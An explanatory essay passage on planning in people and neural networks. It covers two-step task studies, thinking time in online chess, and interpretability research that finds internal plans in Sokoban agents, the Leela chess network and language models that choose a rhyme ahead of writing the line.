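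Trials are most informative when a ship makes its rarer journey. Suppose the player takes the ship that usually flies to the red planet, lands on the purple planet instead, and finds treasure. A model-free learner stores that choosing this ship led to a reward, so it becomes more likely to choose the same ship again. A model-based learner takes into account that the treasure was on the purple planet and that the other ship usually goes there, so it becomes more likely to switch ships. After a common journey, treasure makes both learners more likely to repeat their choice.

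People's choices fall between the two patterns. They tend to repeat a choice after any reward, but the effect of the reward also depends on whether the journey was common or rare. Researchers usually describe this mixture as a weighted average:

value of a ship = w × value from planning + (1 − w) × stored value

where w ranges from 0, for pure habit, to 1, for pure planning. Suppose the best alien on the red planet produces treasure 40% of the time and the best one on the purple planet 60%. A planner values the ship that usually flies to the red planet at 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.46, and the other ship at 0.54. If the stored values after the lucky rare journey are 0.55 and 0.45, players with a w above about 0.56 will tend to switch ships, and those with a lower w will tend to choose the same ship again.

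Dolan and Dayan report that the balance between planning and habit varies widely between people. Participants rely mostly on model-free learning when they have to do another demanding task at the same time. According to Gershman and colleagues, people with a larger working memory tend to plan more. Both findings fit the view that the use of working memory distinguishes deliberate thinking from automatic thinking.

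### Habits that look like plans

The two-step task can measure planning only if habits don't produce the same choices. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, used simulations to show that under certain conditions habits do produce them. For example, an agent could treat "I found treasure on the purple planet last time" as a separate situation and learn from rewards alone which ship does well then. It would then switch ships after a rare journey without predicting where a ship will go. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, found that fairly small changes in the design can also make purely model-free agents produce the pattern that researchers usually take as a sign of planning.

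Planning can also be mistaken for habit. Kuperwajs and colleagues cite research suggesting that some apparently model-free choices come from people who plan with wrong assumptions about the task. Suppose a player believes that a ship tends to return to the last planet it visited. After finding treasure on the purple planet, she would plan to get back there by taking the same ship again, which would look like habit.

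### Whether planning was worth the effort

Even if the task measures planning correctly, it gives people little reason to plan. Kool and colleagues simulated players with many different values of w and found that those who planned more earned hardly any more treasure. They identified five causes:

- The aliens' chances of producing treasure were often similar.
- These chances changed so slowly that habits could keep up.
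- The ships often went to the wrong planet, which wasted good plans.
- Each planet had two aliens, so both planets usually had a fairly good one.
- A single success or failure gave little information about an alien.

The researchers then designed a task without these features. Each ship always flew to the same planet, and each planet had one alien, who gave a number of points that changed quickly. Each trial began with one of two pairs of ships, and each pair had one ship for each planet. This separated planning from habit, because a planner who finds that the red planet gives many points can immediately pick the right ship from either pair, while a model-free learner has to learn about each pair separately. In the simulations, each of the five changes had little effect alone, but together they made the relationship between planning and reward about 230 times as strong.

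Kool and colleagues analysed the choices of 381 people, each of whom had played one of the two versions. In the original task the median w was 0.27, and their statistical model predicted that a pure planner would earn less than half a percent more than someone acting purely on habit. In the new task the median w was 0.48, and the model predicted that a pure planner would earn more than twice as much. The low w in the original task is therefore weak evidence that people plan poorly. Acting on habit earned almost as much and took less effort, so it may have been the rational choice.

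The increase in planning doesn't prove that people weighed its benefits against the effort. Kool and colleagues point out that the new task also had predictable journeys and the possibility of losing points, either of which could have prompted people to plan. In 2017 they reported that people planned more when larger rewards were at stake, but only in a task where planning led to better choices. Predictable journeys can't explain why people planned more for larger rewards within the same task.

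### How people keep planning manageable

When people do plan, they leave out most possibilities. In a 2012 study, Quentin Huys and colleagues asked people to choose a series of moves through a set of connected states, with a gain or loss at every move. The best series sometimes included a large loss that led to larger gains later. As Kuperwajs and colleagues describe the results, people considered several branches of the decision tree but pruned those that looked unpromising, such as branches that began with a large loss.

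Five moves with two options each give 32 possible sequences. If one of the two opening moves leads to a large loss and the person looks no further along that branch, only 16 sequences remain. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, this can discard the best plan. It works well if large losses are seldom worth accepting, but badly when a large loss leads to a larger gain, as when someone pays for a long training course to get a much better job.

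People also limit how far ahead they look. In another experiment that Kuperwajs and colleagues describe, discs of different sizes scrolled down a touchscreen, and participants traced a path through them to maximise the total size of the discs they collected. Their paths were consistent with planning several steps ahead. When they had to limit their planning effort, they tended to plan fewer steps or update their plans less often, but they didn't evaluate each step less precisely. Sezener and colleagues cite evidence that people rely on habitual values for the steps they don't plan, as in the plan-until-habit model.

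A person can also simplify a problem before searching for a plan. According to one theory, people build a mental model of the problem that includes only the details that matter for the plan. Someone crossing a room has to consider the sofa in the way but can ignore the pictures on the wall. In this theory, people choose how much detail to include, because more detail allows better plans but takes more effort to use.

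The successor representation reduces the computation in a different way. For each action, the agent stores how often it expects to visit every later situation. Suppose a driver has learned that turning left at the church usually takes her past a bakery and a station. She can evaluate that turn by adding up what those places are worth to her today, without simulating the trip. If the bakery starts selling something she wants, she can change her choice immediately. But if a bridge on that route closes, her stored expectations are out of date until she learns new ones or works them out by planning. Such an agent could pass the test with the devalued food by combining stored predictions with current values, so passing doesn't prove that an agent simulates the consequences of its actions.

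In most experiments, researchers have to infer how people searched from the choices they made. In a 2022 study, Frederick Callaway and colleagues made the search partly visible by hiding the rewards on a map of possible moves and having participants click on a location to see its reward. They compared the clicks with the best search strategy they could derive for an agent that loses some reward for each step of planning. No simple heuristic was close to the best in every environment, and people adapted their search to the environment they faced. For example, if the largest gains and losses are at the ends of the routes, it makes sense to look there first and work backwards. People still differed from the ideal strategy in systematic ways. Clicking is also an imperfect substitute for planning, because a click reveals new information, whereas planning uses what people already know.

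### Looking further ahead with practice

Laboratory tasks are usually too simple for studying expertise, because people can learn them within an hour. Some researchers therefore use the game 4-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 12 quadrillion positions in which play can continue, far too many to search exhaustively.

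Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a model that predicts people's moves in this game. It scores a position by adding up the weights of useful patterns, such as three pieces in a row with an empty square next to them. It then builds a decision tree by repeatedly extending the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, and removes branches with low scores. To reproduce human mistakes, the model adds random errors to the scores and leaves out some patterns at random before each move, much as a player might miss them when their attention lapses.

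When researchers fit this model to individual players, they find that more expert players search more deeply and overlook fewer patterns. Experts also remember the patterns on a board more accurately. Practice therefore seems to improve both planning and the heuristics that guide it. However, the model assumes that players search, so it estimates how far they look ahead without testing whether they do. It also left out a bias in people's opening moves and some changes in how they play near the end of the game, which researchers found by training a neural network to predict the same players' moves and examining where it did better than the model.

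Psychologists still disagree about how much chess expertise comes from search. Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud in the 1940s and found no difference in how stronger and weaker players searched. Stronger players were better at remembering positions, which suggested that their advantage came from recognising patterns. Later researchers made search harder by putting players under time pressure or having them count backwards as they played. In some studies the experts' play suffered more than the novices', as it would if experts depended more on search. Other studies found no difference in search between the two groups. Kuperwajs and colleagues mention one compromise, that novices become experts by searching better and then grandmasters by recognising patterns better.

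### Thinking time in online chess

A good planner also has to know when planning is worth the time. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested whether people do, using about 12.5 million games from Lichess. They used Stockfish to estimate how much each position rewarded further thought:

benefit of computation = U(best move after a deep search) − U(move chosen after a shallow search)

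The shallow search looked one move ahead and the deep search looked 15 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. U is the player's chance of winning after a move, as estimated by the deep search, ignoring the time on the clock. If the shallow search picks a capture that leaves the player with a 30% chance of winning, and the deep search picks a defence that gives 70%, the benefit is 0.4. If both searches pick the same move, the benefit is zero.

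Players spent more time on positions where the benefit was greater. In games with ten minutes for each player, they thought about 6.7 seconds longer on average when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. The relationship was modestly stronger among better players.

A player can't know the benefit of thinking before doing it, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit that allows for uncertainty about how good each move is. This predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. If two moves look almost equally good at first and a deep search confirms the player's first choice, the actual benefit of the search is zero, but the player had good reason to check. Players did think for longer in such positions. However, the researchers used the deep search to determine how uncertain the value of each move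 was, so players can't have calculated the expected benefit in this way.

Time is also valuable for later moves, because a player whose clock runs out loses. Russek and colleagues measured how the chance of winning fell as players used up their time. Each extra second reduced that chance more when a player had already thought for a long time and when little time remained. People thought longer when the benefit was greater, but by smaller and smaller amounts, as a player who took this into account would. They were less efficient in other respects, because they adjusted too little to the time left on their clocks and played at different speeds in different types of game even when the time left and the position were comparable. The researchers suggest that players may have learned a typical thinking time for each type of game.

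These results concern averages over hundreds of millions of moves, and the measure relies on a chess program whose search differs from a person's. Russek and colleagues found similar results with other ways of estimating the benefit and with other programs, including one trained to imitate weaker players. The results don't show that players calculate whether to think, because a player may have learned a heuristic for when to plan, such as that positions with an exposed king need care.

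### What people can show about artificial networks

The human brain is a network of neurons and people can plan, so a network can plan without external search code. Brain recordings provide more direct evidence of planning inside the brain. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe experiments on the hippocampus, where certain cells are active when a rat is in a particular place. When a rat pauses at a junction in a maze, the cells for places along the possible paths ahead become active in sequence, and the sequences correspond closely to where the rat goes next. Dolan and Dayan report that rats with damage to the hippocampus no longer pause and look back and forth at junctions. In people, researchers have found rapid sequences with 40 to 200 milliseconds between simulated steps, and a slower process that takes about 800 milliseconds per step.

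None of this shows that a trained AI system will plan. A person can think about a chess position for ten seconds or ten minutes, and the brain can reuse the same circuits throughout. If people's ability to plan depends on continuing to think, a forward pass of fixed length may lack an essential part of that ability. People also have a small working memory and get tired. A network has different limits, so it might benefit from storing rules that no person could memorise, or from making comparisons that no person could keep in mind.

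The human research is more useful as a guide to testing AI systems. The simulated players that imitated planning in the two-step task were simple programs that their designers knew did no planning. If those programs can pass a test for planning, a large network with far more stored knowledge can too. A language model that picks a sensible detour when a road closes is not relying on the most rigid kind of habit, but it could be using a learned rule about road closures.

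The timing of planning also complicates such tests. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that people may plan when they receive a reward or rest between decisions, as well as when they choose. A person can therefore choose well by using the results of earlier planning, as AlphaGo Zero's network did when it played without search code. To find out whether a network plans while it chooses, researchers have to examine what it computes at that moment. They can do this more easily in an artificial network than in a brain, because they can record every activation and change any of them.

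## Planning found inside game-playing networks

Researchers have looked for internal planning mainly in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and in the network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which they run without its search code. In both, they found representations of moves that the network had not yet made, and these representations affected its next move. It is less clear whether either network compares alternatives.

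### What counts as evidence of planning

If a network solves more puzzles when it has extra time, that suggests it plans, but doesn't prove it. A chain of heuristics could also improve with time, if each step corrected errors in the previous one.

If a probe can predict future moves from a network's activations, researchers have to check that the probe isn't computing the moves itself. They do this by comparing it with similar probes trained on the raw board or on an untrained network's activations. Even an accurate probe may pick up information that the network never uses.

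An intervention can show whether a network uses the moves it has stored, but even a network that uses them may have stored them as one familiar pattern, much as a chess player remembers an opening. To rule this out, researchers need to describe the circuit, meaning the connections that carry out the computation, and show how it forms possible plans, predicts their results and chooses between them.

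*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) uses a similar standard, under which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. For language models, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts et al., 2025) requires that the model represent a later token and that this representation affect the tokens leading up to it.

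### Sokoban and the network that plays it

In the version of Sokoban these researchers used, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single careless push can make the level unsolvable. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, like the planning problems Bylander studied.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation of model-free planning*, designed a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) for such problems. They wanted it to be flexible enough to learn a planning procedure without having a particular one built in. DRC has a set of memory cells for each square of the board. It updates each cell by combining information from the cell's square and the neighbouring squares, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The usual version has three layers and runs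 them three times before each move, which gives nine sequential steps of computation. It keeps its memory from one move to the next.

DRC learns by model-free reinforcement learning, so it has no separate model of the game and no search code. It earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every move.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the network solved 4.7% more levels when they showed it the starting position ten times before letting it move. This benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. It then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, probably because the network no longer needed extra time to solve the medium ones.

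*Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a presentation by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, describes how the trained agent also gives itself extra time by often walking in circles near the start of a level before it pushes a box. Five moves of pacing lose the agent 0.5 points, so they are worthwhile if they raise its chance of earning the 10 points for finishing by more than five percentage points. Training may have taught the agent a heuristic for when to think, which is to pace when a level looks difficult, so it needn't calculate this trade-off.

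### Reading a plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC agent and looked in its activations for the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Their probes calculated a weighted sum of the 32 activations that a layer stores for the square.

The probes predicted these future events far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network itself must have done much of the computation behind the predictions. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though they sometimes contained mistakes, such as a missing arrow in the middle.

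To see how these plans develop, the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers. The arrows predicted its later behaviour more accurately after each of the early runs, and their accuracy improved overall across the 15. In some levels, the network first marked an obvious but impossible route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it changed which box it would push to which target. The researchers also give examples of planning in levels where walls appear or disappear, like the closed bridge that the van had to plan around.

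They then tried to change the agent's plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and it normally took the short one. They altered its activations to indicate that it would never step onto the short path and would start along the long one. Depending on the layer they altered, the agent took the long path and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with 28% to 34% after random changes of about the same size.

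In another 200 levels, the researchers tried to make the agent push a box along a longer route. This worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes. The arrows also changed in the examples they examined, which suggests that the agent was following a new plan and hadn't just been steered into a different first move.

Bush and colleagues also tested copies of the agent saved during training, and found that they began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode their plans well. All of this is strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker. It consists mainly of examples in which a bad route disappears, and a rule that erases routes near walls would produce the same examples.

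### How the network builds a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the circuit in another DRC network. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. In some channels, a high number on a square means that a box there will later move in a certain direction, such as right. Other channels do the same for the agent. The researchers call both kinds path channels and counted 59 of them.

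When researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier moves, the share of levels that the network solved fell by 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced that share by only 11%. By editing the channels for box and agent movements, the researchers could make the agent take a different move of their choice 88% of the time.

The network builds a path for a box in several stages, which overlap in time:

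1. **Starting at both ends.** When the network receives the board, it activates path channels on squares near each box and each target. These are the beginnings of possible paths.
2. **Extending the paths.** The network applies small sets of weights, called kernels, at every square. One kernel takes an activation in the "right" channel and adds activation one square further to the right, which extends a path forward from a box. Another kernel extends paths backward from a target.
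3. **Turning.** Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, so that a path can turn a corner. These kernels are weaker, so the path tends to continue straight ahead until something blocks it.
4. **Stopping and backtracking.** Walls produce negative activations, which stop the path. The kernels can then carry the negative values back along the path and erase its last few squares. This lets a weaker alternative grow from an earlier square.
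5. **Choosing one path.** If two directions are active on the same square, each reduces the other's activation. The stronger one soon suppresses the weaker one, a process called winner-takes-all.

Other channels compute how the agent can get behind the box to push it, and select the agent's next move. The network also has separate channels for moves more than about ten steps away, which let it plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

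In a level where a box could reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down, both paths were at first almost equally active in the network. Within two moves, one had suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both paths remained active.

They tested backtracking in a similar way. In one level, the path reached a wall, backtracked and took another route. When they changed the negative activations at the wall to positive ones, the path continued through it. They repeated this test on cases from 512 levels where a path had weakened next to a negative activation. The change kept the path from weakening in 85% of cases for the long-term channels and 49% for the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

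Because the kernels extend a path one square at a time, they can also build paths longer than any in training. The network trained only on 10-by-10 boards, counting the outer walls, but it could solve a zigzag level at sizes up to 15 by 15. On larger boards, the activations faded before the path was complete. Multiplying the weights that maintain the path by 1.2 allowed the network to solve the level at sizes up to 25 by 25. This would be hard to explain if the network had only memorised routes.

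The description is incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another. They also found that slightly moving an obstacle or the agent can change the plan for no apparent reason.

### Does it compare plans?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. In their presentation, they define search much as Vendrov does, as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. They also say the network has "sort of a value function". Their paper suggests that the strength of a path's activations serves as this value function, because targets strengthen a path, obstacles weaken it and the network selects the strongest one.

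One of their experiments shows how rough this comparison is. They gave the network two partly built paths from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each missing two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer path, because that path's activation was stronger when its two ends met. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter path two, the network chose the shorter one. This suggests that the network usually chooses short paths because they are complete sooner, not because it measures their length.

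The network's training reward does depend on length. Pushing the box six squares further takes at least six more moves, which reduces the reward by 0.6 points. If the network has a mesa-objective, that objective differs from the base objective in this respect, although the difference rarely matters in ordinary levels.

Planning doesn't require calculating route lengths explicitly, however. Breadth-first search, a standard planning method, explores all routes one step at a time and returns the first that reaches the goal. That route is always the shortest, so the method never has to compare lengths. DRC works in a similar way, but it is biased toward straight lines and stronger activations, so the route it finds isn't guaranteed to be the shortest.

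DRC fits Vendrov's definition of search only in a limited way. It develops several partial paths at once and discards some, but it doesn't score a long list of complete plans. Wentworth's definition requires a procedure that can work towards many different goals. DRC can plan for new arrangements of boxes, targets and walls, but the researchers didn't show that it could use the same procedure for another kind of goal, such as keeping the boxes apart.

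DRC generates possible courses of action, and its kernels predict where each push will take a box. It rejects paths that hit a wall and favours those that reach a target. This is planning, though learned rules determine how it extends each path and which one it chooses.

### Repeating the Sokoban findings

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC networks from different random starting weights and found similar path channels and kernels in them. The mechanism therefore recurs across training runs, although all five networks had the same design.

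In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) had AI agents repeat part of the research in a simulated research community called Station. The AI agents were given a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether such agents form internal plans, but they had no internet access and didn't receive Bush and colleagues' results. Du and Chung had divided those results into 11 findings, and the AI agents' reports contained about eight of them on average. The AI agents were good at finding information about future moves but had more trouble using it to change the Sokoban agent's behaviour. They also missed that the network plans from both ends.

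This experiment measures how well AI agents do research, and adds little independent evidence of planning. Chung also co-wrote the original study, and the experiment reuses its setup. The agents' language models were released after that study, so their training data may have included its findings. Memory alone probably doesn't explain the result, since other research systems using some of the same models recovered at most 19% of the findings.

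### Looking ahead in chess

Leela's chess network is larger than DRC and, unlike DRC, is a transformer. It has 15 layers and about 109 million weights, and it processes each square of the board much as a language model processes a token. It chooses a move in one forward pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the network considers later moves during that pass.

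The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker version did not. These puzzles were more likely to require looking ahead. In one of them, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn has to take it, and then White checkmates with a rook. Counting each side's moves separately, the knight move is the first and the rook move is the third.

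A probe trained on Leela's network identified the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random weights. The test used only puzzles that Leela solved and that had one best line of play, so the 92% figure can't be assumed to hold for ordinary games.

In their first intervention, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original board while replacing the activations on one square with those from the altered board. Doing this in a middle layer on the square where the third move would end had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The other square with the largest effect, excluding squares directly involved in the first move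 or the alteration, had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

They also examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. One head often carried information from the destination of the third move back to the destination of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, removing this one connection, out of about 1.5 million, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18% in Leela's chance of finding the first move. Other heads carry information between squares according to how a particular piece moves. When the third move was a rook move, for example, blocking the rook heads from carrying information away from its destination usually made Leela much less likely to find the first move. These heads seem to help Leela work out what the rook would do there.

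Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead instead of search, because they studied one line of play at a time and didn't test whether Leela compares different lines. They also didn't find out how the network combines look-ahead with heuristics, or how often it looks ahead in easier positions.

### How far Leela looks, and whether it considers alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to longer puzzles. Information about the fifth move affected Leela's choice in most types of puzzle. A probe could also detect the seventh move, but with low accuracy. The seventh move, which is the player's fourth, seems to be near the limit of how far the network can look ahead.

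The attention head that carries information back from the third move also carries it back from later moves. It responds most strongly when a player moves to a square, the opponent captures there, and the player then moves somewhere else. This holds whether the sequence begins on the first, third or fifth move. Leela may therefore reuse one procedure at several points in a line of play. But the procedure depends on a particular tactical pattern, and Cruz says the tests can't be used to distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

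Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which Leela gave roughly equal probabilities. Disrupting the activations for one option's follow-up move often made Leela more likely to choose the other option. This suggests that the network's choice depends on what would follow each move. It is weaker evidence that the network compares the results against a common goal, because when two moves share most of the probability, making one less likely tends to make the other more likely, even if separate heuristics support them.

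### Solutions that Leela finds and discards

Looking ahead doesn't always determine Leela's move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the correct move but the final layer chose another. The paper's dataset contains 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", selected with nearly the same rules that Jenner and colleagues used.

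The researchers repeated the earlier probes and interventions on these puzzles. Leela still represented the correct later moves, and those representations still raised the probability of the correct first move. But its later layers increasingly favoured safe moves over aggressive ones. About 87% of the puzzles required a sacrifice, and Leela usually chose a quiet move. When the researchers changed its activations to weaken the preference for safe play, Leela solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles.

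Leela has a second output that estimates who will win. Sandmann and colleagues applied it to the position after each move, and in 97% of the forgotten puzzles it rated the correct move above the one Leela had chosen. A program that tried both moves and compared these estimates would nearly always have picked the correct one. In these positions, then, a single forward pass chose a move by combining look-ahead with a heuristic that outweighed it, not by comparing its own estimates of each move's result.

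Leela therefore meets less of the standard for planning than DRC does. It represents future moves and uses them, but nobody has described a circuit that generates several lines of play and picks the best. It doesn't clearly fit either definition of search, because there is little evidence that it evaluates many candidates, and these experiments didn't test whether its look-ahead could work towards a goal other than winning.

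### Why these games favour planning

Training a network on Sokoban strongly favours planning. A rule such as "push each box towards the nearest target" will often leave a box permanently stuck. Taufeeque and colleagues' network trained on 900,000 different levels, so memorised routes would seldom have helped. Vendrov expected networks to learn search in random mazes for much the same reason. Sokoban also avoids two difficulties of real-world planning, because the agent sees the whole board and every push has a predictable result.

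DRC's design also helps. Because the network is recurrent, it can reuse the same procedure, which avoids the difficulty Vendrov saw for transformers, which may need a separate copy for each use. DRC carries its plans from one move to the next, so after ten moves it has done 90 sequential steps of computation, whereas Leela has only its 15 layers for each new position. DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, so moving one square along a path is a simple operation.

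These features may not be necessary. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a DRC agent playing a small version of Pac-Man, and in a Sokoban agent with a non-recurrent network. Leela isn't recurrent either, but it learned to imitate moves chosen by a tree search, which may have led it to look ahead. The Sokoban agents learned from rewards alone, so they are better evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce planning.

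Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. Mistakes do less harm in many environments than in Sokoban. A driver who takes a wrong turn can usually go back, so a network that learned to drive in a city would lose much less by relying on habit than one that learned to play Sokoban.

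## How much language models plan before they write

A language model without written reasoning has to choose each token in a single forward pass. It can't delay the choice while it develops a plan, as DRC did in Sokoban by pacing in circles. How much it can plan depends partly on how many steps of computation fit into one pass and partly on what it can prepare while writing earlier tokens.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

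Vendrov's point about sequential steps also applies to large language models. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model that Ma and Rui tested in *Where's the Plan?* (2026), can do a vast number of calculations in parallel in each layer, but it has only 80 layers for calculations that depend on one another.

In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a circuit of fixed depth can compute anything that one forward pass of a transformer can, provided the transformer has a fixed number of layers and limited precision. Limited precision here means that the number of digits stored for each value grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. Each gate in the circuit only checks whether enough of its inputs are on. Theorists call the class of problems that such circuits can solve TC0.

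An ordinary computer can simulate these circuits with very little memory, roughly enough to track a few positions in the input. Most theorists believe this is too little memory to solve the hardest problems in P. If so, no transformer of fixed depth can solve those problems in one pass for inputs of every size. These problems include finding the best policy for a Markov decision process, which Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved P-complete.

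The theorem is about problems that keep growing while the number of layers stays the same. A large model might still solve every problem up to a certain size in one pass, and the theorem doesn't specify that size. It also doesn't limit models that write out intermediate steps, because each written token starts another pass.

Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that a system that takes constant time to produce each token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. Maar, Paperno and colleagues accept in *What's the plan?* (2026) that this argument applies to planning inside a network, but reply that a model could still do a simpler, heuristic kind of planning. People have limited planning ability too, and they still plan ahead when they speak.

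### Searching a graph in parallel

A network can get much further in a few layers if it follows many routes at once. Abulhair Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers to find a path between two points in a graph, a set of points joined by links, and then worked out the method the transformers had learned. For each point, the network keeps a set of the other points reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. For example, if a church leads to a bridge and the bridge leads to a hospital, merging their sets adds the hospital to the church's set.

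The distance covered can double with each layer. In the ideal case, the sets reach one step after the first layer, then two, four, eight and sixteen, so five layers would be enough for the twelve-junction trip. About twenty doublings are enough for a path of a million steps. In 2025 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve this kind of problem for graphs of any size if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

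Saparov and colleagues' networks learned this method only from suitable training data, and they had more trouble learning it as the graphs grew, even when the networks had more weights. The method also needs a list of all the points, which no prompt could supply for the van with twenty parcels. A transformer may therefore be able to search a small map in one pass, but not a large planning problem with a short description.

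### What one token can pass to the next

A transformer can also spread its work over several tokens, because its attention heads can copy information from the stored activations of earlier tokens. It can start computing an answer while it processes the question, then use the results at later tokens.

However, this lets the model do more work in parallel without allowing a longer chain of steps. Layer 40 at one token can use what layer 39 computed at an earlier token, but what layer 39 computed can get back to layer 1 only through the tokens the model writes. In Qwen3-32B, another model in Ma and Rui's study, each token carries at most about 17 bits, because the model chooses it from about 152,000 possible tokens. DRC doesn't have this restriction, because its memory feeds back into its first layer.

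In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested how well models solve competition mathematics problems when they must answer at once, without written reasoning. He estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, from the AI company Anthropic, could solve about half of the problems that take a skilled person three and a half minutes, and that the length of problem that models could solve at this rate had been doubling roughly every nine months. Repeating the problem several times in the prompt raised the model's accuracy from about 45% to about 51%. The repeats added no information or layers, so the model most likely used the extra tokens to do more computation in parallel.

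These results measure everything a model can do without writing, which includes more than planning. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One group of components estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. None of these steps compares courses of action. A model that solves a three-minute problem immediately may be combining many such shortcuts.

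Developers can also add hidden steps of computation. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes a training method in which a model runs its activations forward several steps before it outputs a visible token. On structured planning tasks such as Sudoku, the method did better than ordinary training and than methods that lengthened the input or repeated the computation. This suggests that such tasks benefit from more steps than an ordinary pass provides, though part of the gain may come from the different training.

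### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from poetry. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model might have chosen "rabbit" before it started the line, or it might have written each word as it came and looked for a rhyme only at the end, which Nainani and colleagues call improvisation.

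Lindsey and colleagues looked for features, which are patterns in a network's activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. They found active features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break after "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This changed the rhyming word and the words leading up to it.

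The researchers also activated a feature for "green", a word unrelated to the poem, at the line break, and the model wrote a line ending in "green". When they activated the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. The same change had no effect at other positions in the carrot poem. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some plans.

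*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides this kind of planning into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write a context that suits the word. A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "the capital of Texas", and this may later cause it to write "Austin". This is only forward planning, because the model would write the intervening "is" whatever the capital was.

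### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen tested backward planning with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to represent the coming noun before it writes the article. The experiment covered five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. The two smallest always chose "a", and only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

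The 14-billion-parameter model had active features for "accountant" before it wrote the article. When the researchers set such features to zero, the models chose "an" less often. When they multiplied the features by five where a model had failed, it chose "an" much more often. Neither change had much effect where the right article was "a", the more common choice. The models apparently default to "a" and plan only enough to override it.

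The larger models also chose correctly between "is" and "are" when the number of dogs left depended on a sum. This is stronger evidence of planning than writing "an" before "accountant", because a model might have stored "an accountant" as a single phrase, but probably not "is 1 dog left". Smaller models could do the sum and still write that there "are 1 dog", so they had the information they needed to plan but didn't use it to choose the verb.

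Nainani and colleagues looked for planning in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, as it wrote code. In one task the model had to sort pairs by their second item, which requires writing the number 1 late in the line of code. A feature for "1" was already active before the model wrote a comma that comes earlier in the line. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, so the "1" never appeared and the program failed its test. The model switched between planning and improvising across similar tasks, and even from one token to the next.

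### Why studies of rhyme disagree

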